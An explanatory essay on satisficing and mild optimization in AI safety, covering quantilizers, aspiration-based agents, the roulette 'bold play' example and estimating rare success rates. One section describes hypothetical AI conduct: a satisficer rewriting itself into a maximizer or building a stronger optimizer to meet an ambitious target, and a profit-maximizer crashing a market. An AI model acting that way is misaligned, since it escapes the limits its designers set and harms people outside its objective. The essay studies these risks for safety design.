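# Satisficing with ambitious targets: when "good enough" still demands strong optimization

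## What it means to stop at good enough, and why it was expected to be safe

Satisficing means setting a level that counts as good enough, going through the options until one reaches it, then taking that option and stopping the search. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s as a description of how people and firms choose. AI safety researchers took it up later because they feared extreme behaviour from a machine that always goes for the highest score it can get, and a machine that stops at good enough seemed less likely to behave that way. A machine that stops at good enough is called a satisficer, and the level it has to reach is its target, or threshold.

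The same instruction to stop at good enough applies to both easy and hard targets, though. Almost any competent attempt to paint a car pink will succeed, but curing a disease is so difficult that almost every attempt will fail.

### Where the idea comes from

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his alternatives, can put a value on every outcome and works out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex real-life choices. He proposed a much cruder scale on which an outcome is either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). His example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. He accepts the first offer of at least $15,000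 and is content with it, since he can't know whether a buyer with $25,000 would have turned up a week later.

Simon borrowed the term "aspiration level" from psychologists, who use it for the dividing line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He later introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in his 1956 work. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, reduces the strategy to a search and an aspiration level that can change over time.

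Satisficing was attractive because it saves effort. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal sequences. He looked for a clearly winning position rather than the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the decision-maker knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do better when nobody could list the possible outcomes in advance or carry out the computation needed to optimize.

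Simon wrote that accepting whatever clears a minimum is good enough for practical purposes, provided that one can set the minimum "reasonably". Later discussions of AI tend to leave out this condition. He also wrote that when satisfactory options are hard to find, people's aspiration level may fall, or they may widen the search to options they had not considered. A seller without offers can drop his price or advertise in another city. On Simon's account, more persistent decision-makers adjust more by widening the search and less by lowering their aspiration level.

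A machine with a fixed target is about as persistent as a decision-maker can be, because unless its designers let the target fall, it can adjust only by searching more widely. Simon's satisficers were also people with limited time and ability to calculate, and his theory was meant to explain how they cope. AI safety researchers wanted the same rule to restrain systems that might search very well, which is a much more demanding use of the rule.

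### What satisficing was meant to replace

A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the long-term safety of AI, gives the example in *New paper* (2015) of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

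Profit is a proxy here, meaning a measurable score that the system receives in place of what people want. The trading system's owners also want the market to keep working, but the score measures only profit. This omission hardly matters among ordinary trading strategies, because none of them will bring down the market and the more profitable one is usually better. But a system that searches every possible strategy for the most profitable one may well find a strategy that causes a crash and profits from it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once a system selects for it strongly.

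In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk, Nate Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on one way this comes about. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can influence, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, such as the stability of the market in the trading example, the result can be very bad for them.

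### The hope for finite goals

If the damage comes from pushing a score as far as it will go, a goal that can be finished looks like a remedy. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, defines a "task" as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region of space, with limited time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields more paperclips. Painting one car pink sounds like one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the same example to explain mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to achieve it. The system paints one car pink and then stops, instead of filling the galaxies with pink cars.

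Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, describe the open problem of mild optimization, which is how to build a system that tries only as hard as necessary. They point out that many AI systems of their time were mild only because they lacked the resources and skill to optimize harder, and that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. Some systems were already restrained deliberately. Game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that a human has a chance, and engineers stop training a model early so that it does not fit its training data too closely. For general use, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that designers build agents to satisfice, as Simon's decision-makers do.

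The suggestion has stayed in circulation. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that learn by collecting rewards, several of them gathering resources in the same place. An agent that maximizes will go on gathering long after it has enough, to the cost of the others. Their remedy is a score that falls again once the agent passes a satisfactory amount:

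u = −|ω − R|

Here R is the total reward the agent collects (with later rewards counting for less) and ω is the satisfactory amount. One unit too many lowers the score as much as one unit too few, so the agent has no reason to take more than ω.

A finite goal does not by itself produce mildness, however, because a system can keep working to make success more likely. Soares's talk illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water does not raise the score, but a broom that maximizes its expected score is maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full, and according to MIRI's transcript, it can always find ways to raise that probability. Even at 99.9 percent, with buckets to spare, it keeps fetching water in case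 the cauldron has a leak. The pink car has the same problem, since a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.999 chance.

So "good enough" has to apply to the expected score as well. In the version that Arbital considers less naive, the system may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, and it can stop once it finds one. This rule permits mild optimization, but it also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, however extreme that plan is. Taylor et al. argue that satisficing would work well if the system came across easy strategies before extreme ones. But a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent probability might first consider making as many as physics allows, and that strategy would pass. Bostrom himself acknowledged this flaw. Stuart Armstrong had raised similar doubts before Bostrom's book, in an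 October 2011 post titled "Satisficers want to become maximisers", which is collected on LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page.

One response is to specify how the system picks among acceptable plans. The best-known proposal of this kind is the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions. But there is a second problem, which a better rule for picking might not remove. The pink car example obscures this problem because the request to paint one car is easy as well as finite. Most of the plans that a sensible person would think of (buy paint, hire a body shop) will get the car painted, so a system that stops at the first plan that works will probably stop at an ordinary one.

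Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* opens with a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer by discovering some process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. This goal is also finite, because the system can stop once it has such a process. But sensible people have long been proposing plans without finding a general cure, so to succeed, the system has to look beyond nearly everything they would propose. The stopping rule applies only after that search is over. This raises the question of whether the mildness researchers hoped for comes from stopping, or only from the target being easy.

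### An example with numbers

We can tell the two possibilities apart by keeping the stopping rule fixed and changing the target. Suppose a chemist wants to make a compound and has a huge pool of candidate processes, which differ in temperature, solvent, catalyst and so on. The yield of a process is the amount of product it makes, as a percentage of the most the ingredients could produce. Suppose also that the measured yields in the pool roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them are between 40 and 60.

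Each measured yield is the true yield plus a measurement error. The error is unrelated to the true yield, so the variances of the two (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. True differences between processes account for 80 of the total variance of 100, and measurement error accounts for the other 20. The standard deviation is therefore about 8.9 points for true yields and about 4.5 points for the errors. The chemist wants a high true yield but sees only the measured one, so the measured yield is the proxy.

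Running one of these processes is an action, and the pool supplies the base distribution, which consists of the actions a trusted source, such as a careful person, would produce and the probability of each. We can imagine that competent chemists wrote down every process in the pool and that each is equally likely to be drawn. For the pink car, the base distribution would be the plans a careful person might come up with, with high probabilities for common plans and low probabilities for odd ones.

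The chemist satisfices in Simon's way. She draws a process at random, measures its yield, keeps it if it reaches the target and otherwise draws again. The success rate, p, is the probability that one draw from the base distribution reaches the target. For three targets the normal curve gives these values:

| Target (measured yield) | Standard deviations above the mean | Success rate p | Roughly one process in | Expected number in a pool of one million |
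|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.159 | 6 | 159,000 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.00135 | 740 | 1,350 |
| 95 | 4.5 | 0.0000034 | 294,000 | 3 |

The tail of the distribution is its far end, where scores are rare and extreme. A target of 60 falls short of the tail, and many processes score above it. A target of 80 is well into the tail, and 95 is so far out that about three in a million processes would reach it.

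If the chemist draws processes at random, she needs 1/p attempts on average before she can stop, as shown in the fourth column of the table. Her instruction is the same in every row: take the first process that reaches the target. With time for 1,000 draws, she is almost certain to find a process that measures 60. Her chance of finding one that measures 80 is about 74 percent, and for 95 it is about 0.3 percent. Raising the target from 60 to 80 makes success about 120 times rarer, and raising it from 80 to 95 makes success about 400 times rarer again, even though the second step is smaller.

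The success rate depends on both the target and the base distribution. In a pool with a mean of 85 and the same spread, 95 would be only one standard deviation above the mean, and about one process in six would reach it, so nobody can tell from the number 95 alone whether the target is ambitious. Simon noticed something similar about his house seller, who could compute the ideal acceptance price only with almost complete information about future offers. Without that information, the seller starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts.

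The normal curve is a simplification, because yields cannot exceed 100 and the curve has no upper limit. Under the curve, about one in twelve of the processes that measure 95 or more would exceed 100. This makes almost no difference at 60 and little at 80. At 95, the shape of the real distribution near its ceiling could change the success rate considerably, so the last row of the table gives only a rough sense of scale.

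## Choosing the rule that picks among acceptable actions

A target separates the actions that pass from the actions that fail, but it does not determine which passing action to take. In a pool of one million processes, about 159,000 reach the chemist's target of 60, and the target gives her no reason to run one of them rather than another. A comment under *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, an online post arguing that AI systems need a wide range of acceptable outcomes, describes the extreme case of an AI that gives every possible world a score of 3. Every world is equally acceptable to this AI, so what it does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

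A satisficer can use at least five rules to choose among acceptable actions: maximize the probability of success, accept any policy whose probability of success exceeds a set threshold, search and stop at the first success, sample from the actions that succeed, or aim for an expected result inside a range. These rules differ a great deal when the target is easy. As the target rises, some come to resemble maximizing, and others leave no action to choose.

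### Rules based on the probability of success

Suppose the chemist knows the true yield of every process and must give one to a second laboratory, which will run it once and measure the yield with a fresh error. She succeeds if the measured yield reaches the target.

If she maximizes the probability of success, she is like the broom that keeps fetching water. With a target of 60, a process with a true yield of 70 passes the second laboratory's test 98.7 percent of the time. A process with a true yield of 80 passes 99.9996 percent of the time, so it ranks higher, and one with a true yield of 85 ranks higher still. She ends up with the highest true yield in the pool. She would have chosen the same process with a target of 80 or 95, so lowering the target does not make her optimize any less here. In other problems the target does change which action is most likely to succeed, sometimes drastically,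 as in the gambling example below.

A more relaxed rule accepts any policy whose probability of success is above a set level. A policy specifies what the system will do in every situation it might meet. If the level is 95 percent and the target is a measured yield of 60, the process needs a true yield of about 67.4 to allow for measurement error, and about 26,000 processes in a million qualify. For a target of 80, it needs 87.4, and about 15 in a million qualify. For a target of 95, it would need 102.4, which is impossible. The required probability acts as a second target, so a request that sounds only slightly more careful, such as "a measured yield of 95, and be 95 percent sure of it", can have no solution.

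Another version of this rule sets a target for the expected score, which creates a loophole. Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a target of 9, so it is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. A reader replied that a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips would also satisfy the agent, because the expected number is then 10. The designer can close the loophole by capping the score at 9 before taking the average, which makes the gamble worth almost nothing. But an agent that maximizes the capped average again tries to raise its chance of success.

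### Searching and sampling

Simon's own rule was to search and stop at the first success, so the result depends on the order in which the options turn up. If the chemist draws processes at random with a target of 60, she will probably stop soon at an unremarkable one. With a target of 95, random drawing takes so long that she has a strong incentive to search more cleverly, for instance by adjusting the temperature and solvent of her best process so far. A cleverer search may reach 95 much sooner, but the process it finds need not resemble anything that competent chemists would have written down.

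Conditional sampling removes the dependence on search order. The system draws actions from the base distribution and discards those that miss the target, so the acceptable actions keep their original relative probabilities. A random search that stops at the first success has the same effect, because discarding failures does not change the odds among the successes.

It is also equivalent to quantilizing. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2015 paper while she was a research fellow at MIRI, which described it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. Write b(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution, s(a) for its score and t for the target. The success rate p is the sum of b(a) over all actions with s(a) ≥ t, and conditional sampling picks each action with this probability:

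b(a) / p if s(a) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks each kept action with probability b(a)/q. If q equals the success rate p, the quantilizer keeps exactly the actions that reach the target and picks them with the same probabilities as conditional sampling. Raising the target therefore lowers q, and the chemist's success rates for her three targets are her values of q.

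Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes the same equivalence and calls conditional sampling a slightly restrictive form of quantilizing. One restriction comes from ties. If 20 percent of actions score 1 and the rest score 0, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can keep half of the successes, but a target must admit all of them or none. Kolb adds that setting the target at the highest attainable score makes conditional sampling equivalent to hard optimization.

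A designer who sets q at 0.01 fixes how selective the system is and accepts whatever score the top 1 percent of actions achieves. If the designer sets a target score instead, the system will be as selective as the target requires. But q also limits how much more likely a quantilizer can be to do harm than the base distribution, so a target that is hard to reach weakens that limit without anyone deciding to.

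### Aiming for an expected result in a range

The rules so far all treat a higher score as at least as good as a lower one, but an aspiration-based agent does not. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user names one or more quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, and the agent must make its expected totals fall inside that set. The paper's example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. Buying eleven pieces would miss the aspiration, just as buying nine would.

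With a single quantity, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each situation, and its target range has to lie between them. It then picks an action freely. If that action would make the expected total too high, the agent mixes in some probability of another action that would make it too low, or the other way round. After each step it passes an adjusted range on to the next situation, so that the overall expected total stays within the original range. Dima and colleagues prove that this works when there are finitely many situations, none of them can recur, and the agent knows all the transition probabilities.

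In the chemist's case the range might be an expected yield of 60 to 65. About 85,000 processes in a million have a true yield in that range, but she can also meet the aspiration by tossing a coin between a process that yields 45 and one that yields 80. Controlling the average therefore does not by itself keep the agent away from extreme actions. To address this, Dima and colleagues use the remaining freedom of choice to apply further criteria, such as a low variance of the total or similarity to a default policy learned from people. They advise against optimizing those criteria too, and suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. That argument is more convincing when adequate actions are common.

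As the range moves up, there are fewer processes to choose from. About 350 processes in a million fall inside a range of 80 to 85 on their own, but most pools of that size have none that fall inside a range of 95 to 100. Dima and colleagues treat the ordinary satisficer as a special case in which the top of the range is the highest expected total the agent could achieve. If the bottom of that range rises to meet the top, only a maximizer's policies satisfy the aspiration.

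### How satisficing turns into maximizing

For rules that rank actions by a single score, let A(t) be the set of actions that score at least t. Raising t can remove actions from this set but cannot add any. If there are finitely many actions and one scores higher than all the others, any target above the second-best score and no higher than the best leaves only that action in the set. A system that has to pick from A(t) then makes the same choice as a maximizer, whatever its tie-breaking rule.

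Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, use this deliberately. They study bandit problems, in which an agent faces several levers, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and has to learn from experience which ones to pull. Their satisficing agent gives each lever a value:

value = n × (E − R)

Here n is the number of times the agent has pulled the lever, E is the lever's average payout so far and R is the target. The agent always pulls the lever with the highest value. Suppose it has pulled one lever 20 times with an average of 0.4, and another 5 times with an average of 0.6. With a target of 0.3, both levers pass and their values are 2 and 1.5, so the agent stays with the familiar lever even though the other has a higher average. With a target of 0.5, only the second lever passes, and the agent switches to it. With a target of 0.7,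 neither passes and the values are −6 and −0.5, so the agent pulls the lever it has tried less, in case it is better than it looks.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi set R halfway between the payout probabilities of the best and second-best levers. Using some approximations that they checked in simulations, they calculated that the agent's total loss compared with always pulling the best lever then stays below a fixed limit, however long it plays. Without prior information about the levers, that loss must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls. Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, explain that an agent with such a target is dissatisfied with every lever except the best one, so it keeps exploring until it finds that lever. In this work, satisficing with a demanding target is an efficient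 method of optimization.

These researchers know where the gap between the top two levers is, but someone setting an ambitious target for a new problem usually doesn't. They could easily set the target inside the gap or above anything achievable.

Below that point, satisficing and maximizing still differ in three respects. First, a satisficer gains nothing by exceeding the target. In the chemist's pool, a process picked at random from those measuring 60 or more has an average measured yield of about 65, while the best of a million would measure about 98.6, roughly 33 points higher. The gap shrinks to about 16 points for a target of 80 and less than 2 points for a target of 95, although the normal curve is not reliable so close to 100.

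Raising the target also leaves fewer acceptable actions to choose from at random. If a measurement flaw makes one process look superb, a maximizer will pick that process every time. Assuming all processes are equally likely, a conditional sampler with a target of 60 will pick it about once in 159,000 draws. With a target of 95, the sampler has about three processes to choose from and will pick the mismeasured one about a third of the time.

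The possibility of giving up does not shrink. In about one in thirty pools of a million processes, no process would measure as high as 95. A maximizer would still pick the best process available, and a quantilizer with a fixed q would also have something to pick. A conditional sampler would have nothing to draw from, and an aspiration-based agent would have no feasible range. A satisficer could then stop and tell its operators that the target is out of reach, which may be its most valuable feature. But it has no reason to do so if it is told only to search until something passes, or to maximize the probability of success. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's agent, for example, would go on pulling levers indefinitely, so designers who want a system to give up have to specify when it should.

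### A gambler with 10 chips who needs 80

In the chemist's pool, a satisficer is never more extreme than a maximizer, because there is only one scale and the maximizer is already at the top. In gambling problems, a satisficer can be more extreme. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage wrote the classic book on these problems, and Shepp (2009) retells its premise: the mafia will kill you unless you repay a debt, you have less money than you owe, and you are in a casino.

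Suppose the gambler has 10 chips and needs 80. She bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so she wins the amount of her stake with probability 18/38 (about 47.4 percent) and otherwise loses it. She plays until she reaches 80 chips or has none left. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares timid play, in which she bets one chip at a time, with bold play, in which she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

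Bold play takes her from 10 chips to 20, 40 and 80 if she wins three times in a row, and one loss ruins her. Her chance is (18/38)³, or about 10.6 percent. For one-chip bets, starting from 10 chips with a target of T, the chance of success is:

((10/9)^10 − 1) / ((10/9)^T − 1)

The 10/9 is the ratio of losing pockets to winning ones (20 to 18). With T = 80 this comes to about 0.04 percent, so bold play is about 260 times as likely to succeed. The advantage depends heavily on the target:

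| Target (chips) | First bet in bold play | Success with bold play | Success with one-chip bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 47.4% | 25.9% |
| 40 | 10 | 22.4% | 2.8% |
| 80 | 10 | 10.6% | 0.04% |

If she needs only one more chip, the two strategies start with the same bet and give her similar chances of success. If she needs to double her money or more, under bold play she stakes everything on her first bet.

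The reason is that the casino keeps, on average, 1/19 of every chip she stakes. With one-chip bets, she makes about 189 bets on average, so she stakes about 189 chips and can expect to lose nearly all of her 10. With bold play, she makes 1.7 bets on average, stakes about 28 chips, and can expect to lose only 1.5. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) states Dubins and Savage's theorem that bold play maximizes the probability of reaching the goal whenever the odds are against the gambler, even if she can bet only whole chips. Other strategies can also be optimal, and bold play can stop being optimal if the casino limits the size of the bets.

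A gambler who wants to maximize her expected money doesn't bet, because every bet lowers it, and she goes home with 10 chips. The gambler with a target of 80 leaves with nothing 89.4 percent of the time. She behaves far more extremely than the maximizer, even though she has no use for an 81st chip and will stop as soon as she has 80. This is sensible if the mafia really is waiting outside, but if somebody chose 80 only because it sounded like a good result, she has risked all her chips for very little.

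The odds matter as much as the target. If she won 52 percent of her bets instead, one-chip bets would get her to 80 about 55 percent of the time and bold play only 14 percent. Siegrist shows that timid play is optimal in favourable games with a minimum bet. The maximizer of expected money would stake everything on every bet, because each chip staked now raises the expected total. So the case for satisficing as the milder choice holds when steady, ordinary work makes progress toward the target, but not when ordinary work moves away from it and only a long shot can succeed.

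The other rules lead to different choices for the gambler. If she requires at least a 50 percent chance of reaching 80 chips, no strategy qualifies, and she can stay out of the casino. If she accepts any strategy with more than a 10 percent chance, she can use bold play but not one-chip betting. If she aims for an expected 80 chips, she can't succeed, since no strategy can raise her expectation above 10.

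The result of conditional sampling depends on what is sampled. Imagine 100 gamblers with 10 chips each, of whom 99 make one-chip bets and one plays boldly. Among those who reach 80 chips, about 72 percent will on average be bold players. A system that copies the successful records would therefore mostly copy the bold player, whose luck it cannot reproduce. Kolb warns that when chance affects the outcome, selecting whole histories by their results can make an agent seek risk. Taylor's original quantilizer avoids this by ranking policies by their expected score.

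### Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer

A system that can rewrite its own code or build other systems can also reach its target by handing the job to a maximizer. Armstrong argues that this will often be the easiest way. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so a maximizer's expected score is at least as high, except in cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. If a satisficer could reach its target through some complicated strategy, it could also do so by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that maximizer. For a self-improving system, the rewrite may be simpler. Armstrong concludes that unless designers manage to ban every variant of this move, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

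A commenter on the post gave a case in which rewriting is the only acceptable option. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, and she is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so her expected result is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

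Other readers pointed out that Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, because she could plan to refuse the 9. That is true, but a maximizer would choose the same plan. Her target of 9 is the highest expected result the game allows, so only the best strategy is acceptable, as with the levers. With a target of 8.5, she would not have needed to rewrite herself.

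Arbital makes a weaker claim than Armstrong's title does. It calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others. It may therefore build either another satisficer or a maximizer. It could also start maximizing without fully rewriting itself, because many steps in a system's reasoning involve picking from a ranked list of candidates, and taking the top one is as easy as taking a random good one.

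The main objection is that a satisficer may be permitted to take an action without wanting to take it. If its present course already meets the target, it has no reason to change course. As one of Armstrong's commenters pointed out, a satisficing agent is also not well defined until someone says what it does when it has two ways to meet its goal. Armstrong himself seems to have moved toward this view. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists three of his posts from one week in March 2015, one titled "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and the other two about defining and creating a satisficer with limits.

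On this view, whether an agent would build a maximizer depends on its choice rule. An agent that maximizes its probability of success has a reason to build one whenever that would make success more likely. An agent that accepts any policy above a set probability of success may build one but has no particular reason to. An agent that stops at the first success will build one if the idea comes up early in its search. For a conditional sampler, it depends on how often the people behind the base distribution would build one. Arbital accordingly counts it as an advantage of the quantilizer that it is not just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer.

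If the aspiration has an upper limit, the agent has a reason not to build a maximizer of the same quantity, because the maximizer would overshoot the range. But the agent could still build a powerful system designed only to keep the result inside the range. The upper limit also stops helping once the range extends to the highest achievable value.

The objection therefore works best for easy targets. The commenter who granted that a satisficer above its target has no incentive to change added that a satisficer would surely often be below its target, and with an ambitious target it is below by default. When nearly every ordinary plan falls short, plans that involve building a stronger optimizer make up a larger share of the plans that succeed, so even a rule that picks randomly among successful plans becomes more likely to choose one that builds such an optimizer.

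## Estimating how rare success is and how much harm that allows

Raising the target rules out ordinary actions, and the actions that remain may be more dangerous. If actions drawn from the base distribution succeed with probability p, a system that samples only the successful ones provably does at most 1/p times as much expected harm as the base distribution. A designer needs an estimate of p to use this limit, but for the most ambitious targets there may be no known successes to estimate it from.

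### Expressing a target in bits

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection departs from the base distribution. For conditional sampling it equals log2(1/p) bits, and every additional bit halves the share of actions that pass. The chemist's three targets come to:

| Target (measured yield) | Success rate p | Average draws per success | Optimization pressure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.159 | 6 | 2.7 |
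| 80 | 0.00135 | 741 | 9.5 |
| 95 | 0.0000034 | 294,000 | 18.2 |

Steps between targets are easy to compare in bits, because bits add when probabilities multiply. Raising the target from 60 to 80 takes 6.9 more bits, and the smaller step from 80 to 95 takes another 8.6.

The number of bits, like the success rate, depends on the base distribution as well as the target. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee and the base distribution consists of random motor commands, the robot falls over in nearly every draw, so success takes an enormous number of bits. If the base distribution instead consists of people steering the robot by remote control, and they succeed half the time, success takes one bit.

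Many systems have no fixed target and instead use best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure for comparing best-of-N with conditional sampling is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the actions the system picks, of the base-2 logarithm of an action's new probability divided by its base probability. Conditional sampling multiplies the probability of every passing action by 1/p, so its divergence is exactly log2(1/p) bits.

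For best-of-N, rank each candidate by v, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the best of N draws has density N·v^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of that density is

log N − (N − 1)/N

in natural logarithms, or about log2 N − 1.44 bits when N is large. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this as an upper bound, because the true divergence is lower when single candidates have a substantial probability of their own. In a pool of one million equally likely processes, for instance, no selection can exceed 19.9 bits, which is what it takes to single out one process. The formula would give 28.5 bits for a billion draws.

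With N = 741, best-of-N has a divergence of at most 8.1 bits, compared with 9.5 for conditional sampling at a target of 80. But in 37 percent of cases, none of the 741 candidates reaches 80. To reach 80 in 95 percent of cases, the chemist needs about 2,200 candidates. That raises the bound to 9.7 bits, slightly more than for conditional sampling, which always reaches the target.

### Estimating a success rate from few successes or none

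The chemist knows her success rates only because the example assumes a normal curve. Suppose instead she draws 1,000 processes and none reaches 95. She can be 95 percent confident that the success rate p is below about 0.003, because at any higher rate, at least 95 percent of such samples of 1,000 would include a success. In general, n draws without a success give an upper limit of about 3/n. The true rate in the chemist's example is nearly 900 times lower than her limit.

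A developer testing for something terrible wants an upper limit on its probability. An upper limit is much less useful for setting a target, because the danger there is that p is too small, and 1,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of zero. A developer who overestimates p tenfold underestimates 1/p tenfold, and with it the harm that selection could do.

A single success gives only a rough estimate of how rare success is. If the first success comes on the 741st draw, the natural estimate of 1/p is 741, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 200 to 29,000. After 100 successes, the standard error falls to about 10 percent of the estimate. For a target of 95, getting 100 successes would take about 29 million draws.

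It takes less work to fit a curve to ordinary results and read the rate of success off its tail, but the answer then depends heavily on the choice of curve. For example, Student's t with ten degrees of freedom is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. Rescaled to the same mean of 50 and standard deviation of 10, it puts 14.5 percent of processes above 60, close to the normal curve's 15.9 percent. Above 80 it puts 0.37 percent, nearly three times as many as the normal curve. Above 95, which counts as success, it puts one process in 3,900, 75 times as many as the normal curve. An upper limit on yields would instead make success rarer than the normal curve implies.

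In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a language model would behave over many thousands of requests from tests on a few hundred. For each test request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model never gave one. They transformed these probabilities so that the largest should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then fitted a line to only the ten largest and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

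In one set of tests, on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor whose geometric average was more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but anyone who needs 1/p to set a target would get a figure wrong by the same factor.

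The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, so they were more often too high. Jones and colleagues rightly worry more about low forecasts, which give developers a false sense of security. For a success rate, a high estimate is more worrying. The chemist would get one if she drew a straight line through the top ten of 1,000 measured yields. On the normal curve, going from the best 1 percent to the best 0.1 percent adds about 7.6 points of yield. If she assumes that each further tenfold step adds as much, she will estimate that one process in 70,000 reaches 95, when the true figure is one in 294,000.

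### Making successes more common in the test

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for it, so the chemist doesn't have to extend a curve. Suppose she also has an enriched pool with a mean yield of 95 and the same spread, and that the two pools differ only in how common each yield is. Half of the enriched pool reaches the target. She weights each success by its probability in the original pool divided by its probability in the enriched one, then averages the weights over all her draws, counting failures as zero. With 1,000 draws, this estimates p with a standard error of about 7 percent. Plain sampling would need nearly 60 million draws for the same precision.

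Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea against curve-fitting. For three small language models and eight kinds of random input, they estimated how often the model's top choice would be one particular token (a word or piece of a word). They picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

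Two versions of importance sampling did best. The next best method splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. It assumes the two parts are independent, which lets it turn 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. A baseline that fits a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Fitting a normal curve is also the simplest way to estimate the chemist's success rates, so this result counts against it, although language-model scores may have stranger tails than chemical yields.

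Importance sampling can fail because it has to find successes before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. A search for successful research plans could fail in the same way, giving an estimate of zero regardless of how difficult the target is.

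This happened when Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same models and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The importance-sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. A correction fitted to the known answers had hidden this problem in the 2024 comparison, but nobody could fit such a correction in real use. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest events.

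Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into stages. For a target of 95, the chemist could estimate the share of processes above 60, then the share of those above 70, and so on through 80, 90 and 95. The shares are about 16, 14, 6, 2 and 11 percent, and their product is 3.4 in a million. None of these shares is hard to estimate if she can generate new processes above each level in their original proportions. Parulekar and Liu do this by making small random changes to the model's internal state, guided by a fitted distribution of typical states. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered than those of the recombination method, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

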